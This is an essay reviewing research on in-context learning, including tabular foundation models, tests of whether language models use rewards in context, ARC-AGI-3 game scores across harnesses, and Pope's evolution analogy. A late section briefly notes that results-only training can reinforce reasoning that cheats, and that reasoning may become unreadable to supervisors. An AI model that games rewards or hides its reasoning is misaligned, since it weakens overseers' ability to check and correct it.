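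Prior Labs, the company that now develops these models, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. The comparison used the company's own benchmarks, 13 datasets with up to a million rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claims first place on seven public benchmarks. It also reports that conventional neural networks, tuned and combined for each dataset, still did best on large tables, on predictions about later dates, and on predictions about groups missing from the known rows, such as a new hospital. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competing methods on later dates and new groups.

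Results on medical data are also mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease. XGBoost scored higher on two collections of hospital records, with 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports the result stated in its title. TabPFN is therefore a very good learner on small tables and a competitive one on large tables, where long tuning for the particular dataset can still be worthwhile.

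The comparison of medical datasets also raises doubt about whether more parameters help. A half-depth variant of TabPFN-3 scored within 0.003 of the full network on all eight datasets, so much of the network's depth seems to contribute very little, at least on these tables.

Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, studied scale more systematically, with over 6,000 training runs of a simplified TabPFN. Performance kept improving with training computation on every measure they used. They fitted the error $L$ as a function of computation $C$ with

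$$L(C) = A C^{-\alpha} + L_0,$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ set how fast the error falls and $L_0$ is a floor it never goes below. The floor doesn't contradict the scaling claim. Some outcomes in any table are partly random, so even an ideal learner would make errors, and a curve can fall throughout the measured range while still heading for a floor.

More computation helped most when the synthetic tables also grew in rows and columns. Training only on small tables did worse, as did using the full range of sizes from the start. The best way to divide the computation depended on the test. Performance on new synthetic tables required more parameters, while performance on real tables benefited more from additional synthetic data. This supports the part of the scaling claim about training tasks more than the part about network size. Hog and colleagues also warn that choosing the best settings on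 a handful of datasets makes results look better than they are, which applies to much of this field. For one common measure, they needed 20 datasets to reduce this bias to the level of ordinary fitting error.

### DiscoRL

DeepMind's DiscoRL is another learned learner that beats human designs, but it isn't an in-context learner. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used an outer search to find an update rule, which determines how a reinforcement learning agent changes its weights after each batch of experience. In simplified notation,

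$$w_{t+1} = w_t + U_\eta(w_t, \text{experience}),$$

where $w_t$ stands for the agent's weights and $\eta$ for the numbers that define the rule $U$. The outer search adjusts $\eta$ so that agents using the rule end up with higher scores. Unlike the weights of an in-context learner, $w$ changes throughout the agent's life.

An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, aimed to discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Human designers usually have the agent predict future reward. Oh and colleagues' rule makes predictions with a different meaning, which reflect things such as whether a large reward is approaching or how uncertain the agent's next choices will be.

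According to the summary in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a learning rule found by search, called Disco57, outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games. The middle half of its scores averaged 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule also worked on benchmarks that the search had never used, including the dungeon game NetHack. A search over more varied environments produced a stronger rule.

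These results concern the final performance and breadth of a learner that changes its weights. They are good evidence that an outer search can design a better learning algorithm than people have, and that variety in the training environments helps it do so. Because the learner's weights change, the results are not evidence about how much a network can learn with its weights fixed. An AI system that used such a learning algorithm after release would be closer to the kind Byrnes worries about, which keeps changing its weights as it works.

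### The gain from context in small and large models

The best-known evidence for the sceptics comes from language models. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured how much better a model predicts text once it has read more of it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{loss at token } 50 - \text{loss at token } 500.$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared models ranging from a tiny one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. After an early stage of training, every model improved its predictions by about the same amount between an early position in the text and a later one. The paper describes this as one of its stranger observations. Choosing other positions changed little, and by some definitions the small models gained slightly more.

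The large models predicted better throughout the text, but they built up their whole advantage near the start, most of it within the first ten tokens. A model can't learn much from ten tokens, but it can use them to identify a subject covered in its training. Stored knowledge therefore probably explains a good part of the lead, as Olsson and colleagues suggest.

The models form induction heads during this early stage. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it will follow again. Olsson and colleagues believe induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, at least in small models. They are much simpler than the learned search that Hubinger and colleagues worried about, and the study found no sign of such search.

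However, a constant gain doesn't quite mean a constant ability to learn. Loss is logarithmic, so equal drops in loss multiply the probability of the right word by the same factor. Suppose that reading more text lowers the loss by 0.4 in two models, from 3.5 to 3.1 in the small one and from 2.4 to 2.0 in the large one (invented numbers). The typical probability given to the right word then rises by half in both, from 3.0 to 4.5 percent in the small model and from 9.1 to 13.5 percent in the large one, but the large model gains about three times as many percentage points. Olsson and colleagues also point out that a large model's gain is probably harder to get, because the model has already made the easy improvements by token 50.

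Recent table-prediction models show the same difficulty with more data in the context. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) tested several of them on a dataset of cooking times:

| Model | Parameters | Error with 10,000 rows | Error with 640,000 rows | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 58 million | 0.4917 | 0.4870 | 0.0047 |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 84 million | 0.4961 | 0.4862 | 0.0099 |
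| TabPFN-3.5 | 220 million | 0.4909 | 0.4842 | 0.0067 |

The largest model had the lowest error at both table sizes, and its lead over TabPFN-3 was wider on the larger table. The middle-sized model gained the most from the extra rows, mainly because it started with the highest error. The extra rows cut each model's error by only 1 to 2 percent, and the models differ in design as well as size. Still, these reductions show that an in-context learner can keep improving after hundreds of thousands of examples, which is relevant to its asymptotic performance.

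Ordinary text and real tables make it hard to tell whether scale improves in-context learning, because a larger network may have learned more about them in training. AdA's hidden rules are a better test. The task generator produces them at random, so a larger network can't have memorized the rules of a new task and has to discover them. It could still have learned better ways of searching, but that would be an improvement in learning ability, which the sceptics doubt scale provides.

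## How well language models learn within a context

AdA's training rewarded it for experimenting. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, and it isn't obvious that this teaches them to learn from their own successes and failures. Many developers of agent systems assume it does, and keep past attempts and scores in the context so that the model's next attempt will be better. Rising scores alone don't show that the model is learning from this feedback, since it may just be copying earlier attempts.

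### Past attempts with true and false rewards

Song, Moeini and colleagues took the optimistic side in *Reward Is Enough* (2025), whose subtitle calls language models "in-context reinforcement learners". In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon and colleagues tested that idea by changing the rewards in the context. (This is a different team from the one that trained agents around hidden hazards.)

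They used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and a text game called ScienceWorld, in which an agent carries out school science tasks over many steps. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The model, Qwen-3.5-9B, worked on 40 tasks from each set, with 50 attempts per programming problem and 10 per ScienceWorld task. Its prompt contained earlier attempts at the same task in one of four versions:

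- with their true rewards;
- with flipped rewards, so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best;
- with random rewards;
- with no rewards at all.

All four versions, with true, flipped, random or missing rewards, stayed well above a baseline with no past attempts and improved in much the same way. A model that relied on the rewards should have done badly when they were flipped. True rewards did slightly better than flipped ones on the programming problems, but they had no statistically significant advantage over random or missing rewards on any of the three benchmarks. True rewards could still have a sizeable benefit, since the 95 percent confidence interval for their advantage over no rewards on HumanEval+ ran from −5.6 to +13.0 percentage points.

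In these runs, each version built up its own collection of attempts, so the prompts differed in more than their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with fixed memories. For each problem they collected five attempts made without any context, then showed a model the same five under each kind of reward. Six models tried 30 problems from each programming set, giving 360 pairs of a model and a problem:

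| Outcome with true rewards | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement on the baseline | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but flipped or random rewards did at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and true rewards did best | 14 | 3.9% |

The figure of 14 probably understates the effect of reward. If rewards made no difference and ties never happened, true rewards would do best by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, but they did best in fewer than a tenth. Ties were therefore probably common, perhaps because seeing any attempts was enough for a model to solve many of the problems every time. Such problems can't show whether rewards matter.

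### How much the models copy

Kwon and colleagues also measured how far an attempt in the context makes the model produce it again. For an attempt $\tau$ at a problem $q$, with a memory $M$ of ten attempts, they calculated

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\}),$$

averaged over the attempt's tokens. This is how much likelier the attempt becomes because it is in the memory. With no rewards shown, $\Delta$ was 0.416 for the worst attempt and 0.162 for the best. A value of 0.416 means that each token became about 50 percent more likely on average. The memory also raised the share of new programs that matched one of the ten old ones from 16.3 to 34.3 percent.

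Rewards shifted these numbers in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. Labelling the worst attempt with its true low reward reduced its $\Delta$ from 0.416 to 0.360, and labelling it with a false high reward raised $\Delta$ to 0.474. Kwon and colleagues state that reward has about 14 percent of the effect of showing the attempt, based on the larger of these shifts (0.058 out of 0.416). The full difference between the low and high labels is 0.114, or 27 percent of 0.416.

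The figure also describes only the worst attempts. When the model was shown the best attempt, the share of its outputs that reproduced that attempt rose from 1.1 to 1.8 percent, and adding the attempt's true reward raised it to 3.0 percent. In that case the reward had more effect than seeing the attempt, although rates this low may be noisy.

An attempt's position in the prompt mattered much more. When the best attempt came last, the model reproduced it 13.2 percent of the time. Instructions and zero rewards did little to reduce copying. About 27 percent of the model's programs still copied something from memory when every reward was set to zero, and 30 percent did when the model was explicitly asked to try a different direction. An agent that fills its context with failures may therefore make further failures more likely.

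Corrupting the copied material barely changed the model's score on MBPP+. It scored 0.245 with a memory of its own earlier attempts and between 0.242 and 0.251 after the researchers shuffled the lines, spliced attempts together or inserted syntax errors. Attempts at a different problem lowered the score to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a useful memory needs real attempts at the right task, but not correct ones. The evidence from ScienceWorld is less clear, since the model did about equally badly with its own history (−42.2) and with attempts at other tasks (−43.0). This comparison also has no run without a memory, so it doesn't show how much the intact attempts helped.

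Part of the problem is how the rewards are presented. In ScienceWorld, flipped rewards led to clearly worse results than true ones once words such as "failure" and "partial success" replaced the numbers. Software around the model can also use the rewards to choose which attempts go in the prompt. On the programming problems, prompts containing the highest-scoring attempts worked better than prompts containing the lowest-scoring ones. Another method, Reflexion, has the model write a summary of what went wrong and read that instead of the raw attempts. This reduced copying to below the level with no memory, and on ScienceWorld it scored about as well as raw attempts with true rewards.

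Kwon and colleagues tested only small or mid-range models. The open ones had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. None had more than 100 billion parameters, and Kwon and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, as a counterargument to the view that labels hardly matter. The programming tasks also gave the models little to learn from, because a pass rate of 40 percent shows that a program has a fault but not which tests failed.

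Still, the results fit the claim that training data limits the inner learner. Kwon and colleagues note that the reported successes of this method come mostly from tasks where a capable model could already produce the high-scoring attempts. A memory can make such attempts more frequent without giving the model any new ability.

### Many examples in the prompt or in the weights

Language models do use labels when nothing else in the prompt contains the answer. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Confavreux, Singh and colleagues gave models pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line at a hidden angle split the 10,000 possible pairs into two classes with the meaningless names "Baz" and "Rud", and only the labelled examples showed where the line was.

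The main model, Llama 3 8B, read up to 200 examples of each class in its prompt. At every step, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on the same examples. Reading and fine-tuning improved accuracy on new pairs at a similar rate per example, and reached similar accuracy after 400 examples. This is close to the test of the context limit proposed earlier, but the examples fitted easily in the context window, so the harder half of that test remains open.

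The two copies made different mistakes. The prompted model was biased towards a rule that was probably common in its training, which is to check which of two numbers is larger. That rule corresponds to a line at 45 degrees, so the model's line was too steep when the true angle was 30 degrees and too shallow when it was 60 degrees. The fine-tuned model showed a weaker bias of this kind.

The order of the examples also easily misled the prompted model. If the labels strictly alternated, it gave every new pair the same label, the one that continued the alternation, whatever the numbers were. It did this even for pairs whose correct label was in the prompt. A label pattern that repeated only every eight examples had little or no effect. The alternation error looks a lot like the copying that Kwon and colleagues found, because the model had the information it needed but followed a surface pattern.

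Fine-tuning pushed the network's representations of all the inputs towards two clusters, one per label, while prompting preserved more of the differences between inputs. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this may explain why fine-tuning on a few examples sometimes generalizes poorly. Other work they survey has found results in both directions. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that prompting generalized better than fine-tuning on a range of tasks, but that fine-tuning could catch up in some cases with augmented data. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found fine-tuning better on other tasks. Results from one simple classification problem therefore don't establish a general rule. Several newer and larger models also did worse on that problem than Llama 3 8B, so greater scale didn't guarantee better performance.

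### Structure that forms in context but goes unused

A model can also pick up information from its context and fail to apply it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) built hidden maps by assigning an unrelated word to each position on a line or a square grid. The model read pairs of neighbouring words from a line, or the words along a random walk through a grid, where each step moves to a neighbouring position. Nothing in the prompt described the map.

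Four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, worked out much of the map. As they read more, their internal representations of words that were neighbours on the map moved closer together, and distances between representations came to match distances on the map. The models could also continue a walk with a valid next word if they did so immediately, but they struggled when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came a few formatting tokens later. Their representations of the map were just as accurate in that case, so the models had the information but weren't using it.

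In a harder task, the models had to reason about the map. The prompt gave the walk and then several examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", each pairing a starting word with the word at the destination. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did poorly, with their best results around 40 percent on the 4-by-4 grid. Simply naming a neighbour seen in the walk would score 33 percent there on the one-step rule. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some of the models scored above 75 percent on the same grid. These models could learn the rule from examples but had trouble applying it to a map they had inferred themselves.

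Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some had moderate success with lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids, even after 1,500 steps of walking. When given the coordinates, the Gemini models made almost no errors. Without written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, while Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better.

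The models learned the map quickly and could use it to predict the next word, the one task that resembled their training, but they could not use it flexibly for anything else. They were limited more by how broadly they could apply what they learned than by how fast they learned it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result may not hold for later ones.

### Training a model to explore

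If ordinary training leaves models poor at exploring, developers can reward exploration directly, as RL² did for small agents. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to mathematical reasoning in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*. They use "exploration" to mean proposing, checking and revising several ideas within one chain of reasoning.

They start from the premise that a long chain is unlikely unless training favours it. If the chance of stopping at each token is always at least $\epsilon$, the probability that a chain reaches $L$ tokens is at most about $(1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1 percent (an invented figure), only about 1 chain in 3,000 would reach 8,000 tokens. A model in training therefore rarely produces the long searches from which it might learn the value of searching.

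Wang and colleagues changed the reward to

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{repetition}}.$$

The length term penalizes only wrong answers, by 0.1 for every 3,000 tokens their reasoning falls short of a target. The repetition term penalizes reasoning that keeps reusing the same ten-token strings, because otherwise the model could fill the extra length with padding. Directly rewarding the number of different strings had failed because the model learned to raise the count without reasoning better.

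The new reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.4 to 53.8 percent, and a further round of training with longer chains of reasoning raised it to 56.3. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the average rose only from 66.1 to 67.6 percent, and one of the three scores fell slightly. The model also kept improving when it was allowed to reason at greater length than in training, whereas the ordinary version levelled off or got worse.

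So outer training can strengthen a search that happens entirely in the context. But these experiments don't test whether the model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment from observation, because it never acts on anything outside its own text.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, tests that kind of learning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels gradually combine the mechanics that earlier ones introduced. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set.

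The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a completed level as

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the number a typical successful human player took, with a cap on how much a model can gain by beating people. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones score zero. Reasoning between moves is free, so the score measures sample efficiency and ignores computation. The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it, not that an average player would complete them all.

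Scores on the official harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game, rose very quickly during 2026:

| Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release in March) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9 percent for Astra on a different harness. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent is Astra's 62.7, not the 99.9 that news reports often use.

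GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from the same features. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Astra has the same weights on both harnesses, so the gap between its scores is useful evidence about in-context learning. On the standard harness it loses most of its reasoning between moves, which shouldn't hurt so much if its skill lay entirely in its weights. Some of the drop in score must have other causes, since a model without its earlier reasoning also forgets half-finished plans. But a good part of the performance evidently depends on what the model works out and retains during the game. The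 amount of reasoning per move also mattered much less when Astra could keep the results. Across all reasoning settings, its scores ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 percent on OpenAI's harness and from 17.5 to 62.7 percent on the standard one.

At its highest reasoning setting, with OpenAI's context management, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. On the standard harness, it kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that it invented as it played. When it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize found that once a model had worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people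 even in games they could solve.

By this measure Astra's sample efficiency is excellent, but the standard run cost $26,098 for 55 private games, or about $475 per game. Human testers earned roughly $13 per game attempted.

This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models only copy their context. Several differences between the two sets of results could explain the contrast. Astra is far more capable than any model Kwon and colleagues tested, and a player in a game sees what each action did, which is much more informative than a single score for a whole program.

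### Better learning or better preparation

In a statement OpenAI published with the release, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described Astra as a step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments. The scores alone can't establish this, because training on similar games would affect them in much the same way as a better learning procedure.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a game follows one of many possible sets of rules, and each well-chosen action halves the possibilities. A model that starts with 1,024 equally likely sets needs ten actions to find the right one. Another model has trained on similar games and can narrow the field to 8 before it starts, so it needs three. If people also need three, the models score 9 percent and 100 percent. Both models learn from each action in the same way, but the second has a better prior. It would lose that advantage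 in a game with unfamiliar rules.

Developers had the time and the incentive to supply such a prior. The foundation thinks something similar happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's numerical colour code in its reasoning even though the prompt never mentioned it. A developer can generate millions of similar tasks, have a model solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. To make this less effective, the foundation designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the 25 public ones, with limited overlap in their mechanics.

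Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 percent when it used software that researchers had built around a few public games. On another public game, its score stayed at zero. The model's weights were the same in each case, so a score can rise sharply when a model receives the right strategy, without any general improvement in learning.

Later models also show signs of narrow gains. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and that the company hasn't explained the model's improvement. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules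 in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzle games, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. The comparison also isn't evidence about Astra.

Better perception could also account for some of the rise. *DiG-bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of text-based games, also reports a test on five games outside the benchmark that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text instead of grids. People needed fewer steps than models on the original games, but they no longer had that advantage on the text versions. Some of the models' early trouble may therefore have come from reading the grid rather than learning the rules. However, the imitations are only approximate, since some of the original puzzles are spatial, and the foundation takes the 97.1 percent score as proof that Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough.

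Other experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could erase the model's memory between levels and count how many more actions it needs, which would measure what it had learned from the earlier levels. They could also train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their data include puzzle games, then test both on a kind of game that neither has met. Outsiders can't run this second experiment with Astra because they don't know its training data, though DeepMind's team could say exactly which tasks AdA had practised.

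Astra nonetheless comes closer than any of the regression networks to being a serious counterexample to the data limit. A counterexample would have to start out performing poorly on a kind of task far from its training. Random play almost never completes a level beyond the first, and Astra has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. However, nobody outside OpenAI can check how far those games were from its training.

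## How much optimization happens in use compared with training

Astra's game scores show that a language model can learn a lot within a context, but they don't measure how that learning compares with the training that produced the model. Pope's forecast depends on this comparison. He attributed the human jump to a gap of over a billion to one between an inner and an outer loop, and he doubted that a resource gap of even several orders of magnitude was plausible in AI.

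### Counting steps in an open model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, contains enough detail for a rough calculation. DeepSeek trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, and the model can read a million tokens at once. The report doesn't state the number of weight updates, but it gives the largest batch (the amount of text behind one update) as 94.4 million tokens. Earlier batches were smaller, so the number of updates was at least

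$$\frac{33 \times 10^{12}}{94.4 \times 10^{6}} \approx 350{,}000.$$

One full context is 1 part in 33 million of the training data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would be 1 part in 15 million. The share of computation is smaller still. By a standard rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so one full context uses about a hundred-millionth of the computation that went into training. (This leaves out the extra cost of attending to a long context.)

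The number of inner steps per outer step depends on what counts as a step. Most rows of this table count each token read as one inner step:

| Comparison for V4-Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Tokens in a full batch, per weight update | 94.4 million |
| Tokens in one full context, per weight update | 1 million |
| Tokens in one context early in training, per weight update | 4,000 |
| Tokens in one full context, per weight update in the whole of training | about 3 |
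| Computation spent reading in training, relative to computation spent working out weight changes | about 0.5 |

The second row is closest to Pope's comparison, because it follows a single learner for as long as it lasts. A brain's 1.26 billion updates per generation are about 1,300 times a million. At the start of training, V4-Pro's contexts were only 4,000 tokens long, which makes the gap about 300,000-fold. The effective length was often even shorter, because DeepSeek packed several documents into one sequence and blocked the network from using one document while it read another, so the inner learner effectively started again with each document.

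The last row supports Pope's doubt most directly because he was writing about resources. During this training, the inner loop used about half as much computation as the outer loop.

Training may also include little practice with full-length contexts, whereas evolution always selected on whole lifetimes. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia describes a late training phase in which each weight update used 16 contexts of 1,048,576 tokens. The phase covered 34 billion tokens, or about 2,000 updates and 32,000 contexts. Nvidia then alternated between long and short contexts for another 17 billion tokens, because the long ones had slightly hurt the model's performance in mathematics.

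### Why the counts are rough

Token count is a poor measure of how much a model learns. An agent in the dark room may take 60 steps that each rule out one cell, then one step that reveals the goal. A model can learn almost nothing from a million tokens of routine logs, yet solve a game it had always failed after reading one sentence that describes the right strategy.

A weight update is also a poor unit, because the number of updates depends on the batch size. If DeepSeek had doubled its batch size, it would have made half as many updates on the same data, and every per-update ratio for full batches would have doubled. An update also adjusts a network of 1.6 trillion parameters in response to millions of unrelated passages, whereas a token in context affects only that context.

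Context can matter more than its share of the data suggests when it is especially relevant to the task. Suppose, for illustration, that the training data contained 100,000 tokens about a software library, and a user gives the model a million tokens of the library's code. The context is still a tiny fraction of everything the model has read, but it contains ten times as much about the library as the training data did. The model can therefore learn most of what it knows about the library from the context, although it relies on training to be able to read code at all.

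The ratios are useful for judging whether AI training resembles evolution, but they can't settle how strong an in-context learner is.

### Chains of thought as an inner loop

Pope wrote in 2023, before developers commonly used reinforcement learning to train models to write very long chains of reasoning. A reader later asked him whether such training meets his three conditions: a deliberately created inner optimizer whose objective includes no human values, far more optimization in the inner loop than in the outer loop, and no supervision of the inner loop by the outer one.

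Training by final results changes the ratio by giving the network less feedback per token. In ordinary text prediction, the network gets feedback on every token. If a chain of 100,000 tokens ends in an answer graded only as right or wrong, the network gets at most one bit of feedback for the whole chain. Evolution's feedback is also sparse, since selection depends on how many offspring an animal had and not directly on what it learned.

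Training uses that result differently, however. DeepSeek trained the specialist versions of its model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that has the model attempt each problem several times. In its basic form, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct attempt scores about 1.73 and each of the six failures scores about −0.58. Gradient descent then makes every token of the successful chains more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely. So training stores in the weights the reasoning that led to success, not only the fact that it succeeded. Evolution can't do this, because what an animal learns isn't written into its offspring's genes.

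A reply to the reader's question made the same point and added that developers can design a reward that depends on the contents of the reasoning, so the outer loop can supervise the inner one. The reply also noted that the model begins each chain of reasoning with concepts learned from human text, including concepts of human values. Its weights carry over from one chain to the next, while a newborn animal gets nothing comparable from its parents' lifetimes.

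The answer is strongest on the second condition, because a single chain in V4-Pro can't exceed a million tokens, far fewer than a brain's billion updates. The challenge is stronger on the first condition, because a reward for correct answers isn't based on human values. The model's human concepts may help it understand those values, but that doesn't guarantee it will act on them.

On the third condition, the reply shows only that supervision is possible. If training rewards only results, it also reinforces chains of thought that reach the right answer by cheating. The person who replied thought that optimizing the chain of thought was a bad idea anyway, for reasons unrelated to evolution. They also expected developers to replace written reasoning with internal representations that suit some problems better than human language. People will find it much harder to supervise reasoning they can't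 read.

Another commenter, on a copy of Pope's post titled *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, applies the conditions to the whole AI industry. In this comparison, each new training run is the inner optimizer, and the outer optimizer is the competition between developers, in which successful methods attract money and imitators. Many training objectives don't include human values, and some developers may wait until a run finishes before testing it thoroughly. The commenter thinks the argument depends partly on whether careless developers will remain influential and whether one run could produce important abilities that earlier ones lacked.

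This comparison is about outer training, not in-context learning, but it raises the question of what one training run passes to the next. Some new models now start from earlier weights, whereas Pope had assumed that each one starts from scratch. For example, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began with the compatible core of its predecessor's weights and then trained on about 12 trillion more tokens. Developers also keep their data, code and methods, so the industry already passes on far more than animals do.

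### The dispute over autonomous learning

Kulveit compared a language model's loss of its context to an animal's loss of its learning at death. Commenters in the same thread argued at length about how much this loss matters.

The commenter who had compared training runs to inner optimizers argued that language models lacked "autonomous learning". AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, kept improving its weights for as long as it trained. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month would also come out with more and better permanent knowledge, without being given any new data. Repeating the same training data soon stopped helping a language model, and the commenter expected that training one endlessly on its own answers would go badly wrong. If someone made autonomous learning work reliably, progress might become very fast, as it did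 when AlphaZero surpassed humans within days.

A second commenter replied that autonomous learning is nothing special unless training data run out. Developers could already have a model improve by proving theorems, but learning from good text took less computation. The commenter guessed roughly that autonomous learning would need less than 100 times as much computation as learning from text for the same gain, and perhaps only about five times as much after some work. Progress would be abrupt only if nobody found even a mediocre method for years and then someone found an excellent one.

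In reply, the first commenter compared two ways a person could spend a week preparing an AI experiment. They could read randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word, or they could reread difficult passages, follow promising leads and stop to think. The second commenter agreed that the latter would be far better for a person, but thought that with the methods available then, most of the computation for an AI should still go into predicting text.

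The first commenter then argued that a week of study makes a person permanently smarter, and that learning in weights can do things that learning in a context window can't. By analogy, they said, no set of sights and sounds could give someone a deep understanding of chemistry in ten minutes. The second replied that developers can usually distil what a model achieves by thinking at length into its weights fairly easily, but that this might not apply to learning how to learn.

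The chemistry analogy is less persuasive for current context windows. At Pope's rate of two brain updates per second, ten minutes is 1,200 updates, while a million take nearly six days. Six days still aren't enough for most people to master chemistry from scratch, but a language model has already read a lot of chemistry and can use a whole textbook while it works. Another possible answer is that an AI could store what it learns in external memory or a very large hidden state, which would then be its equivalent of synapses instead of its weights.

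Experiments give some support to each side. Genewein and colleagues found a case in which changing the weights could produce a behaviour that no ordinary prefix could. But Confavreux and colleagues found that reading 400 examples raised accuracy about as much as fine-tuning on them. The first result shows that the two kinds of learning aren't equivalent, but neither experiment tested a subject that takes months to learn, where the first commenter's claim matters most.

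### Ways to keep what a model has learned

A memory file is the simplest way to carry gains from one context to the next. An agent writes down lessons from one task and reads them before a later one, without changing its weights. Astra's notes on the standard harness preserved useful discoveries, but each set was used for only one game. An agent that keeps lessons from many tasks has to fit them all into its context or choose which to read. If it writes 500 tokens of lessons per task (an invented figure), the file will fill a million-token window after 2,000 tasks.

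Developers can also save the context as the intermediate results a transformer computes while reading it. The transformer uses these results again when it reads later tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing most of them on disk to save computation. When another request begins with the same text, the model can reuse the stored results instead of reading that text again. In principle, the same method could let an in-context learner resume where it left off, or let developers start many copies from one that has already learned something.

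An agent's saved context is easier to copy than to merge with another agent's. The stored results for each token depend on the text before it, so an engineer can't simply join two agents' saved contexts and get one agent that has learned from both. The agents could exchange written notes, but these would take up space in both contexts. Gradient descent, by contrast, can combine lessons from millions of contexts in the weights without making the network larger.

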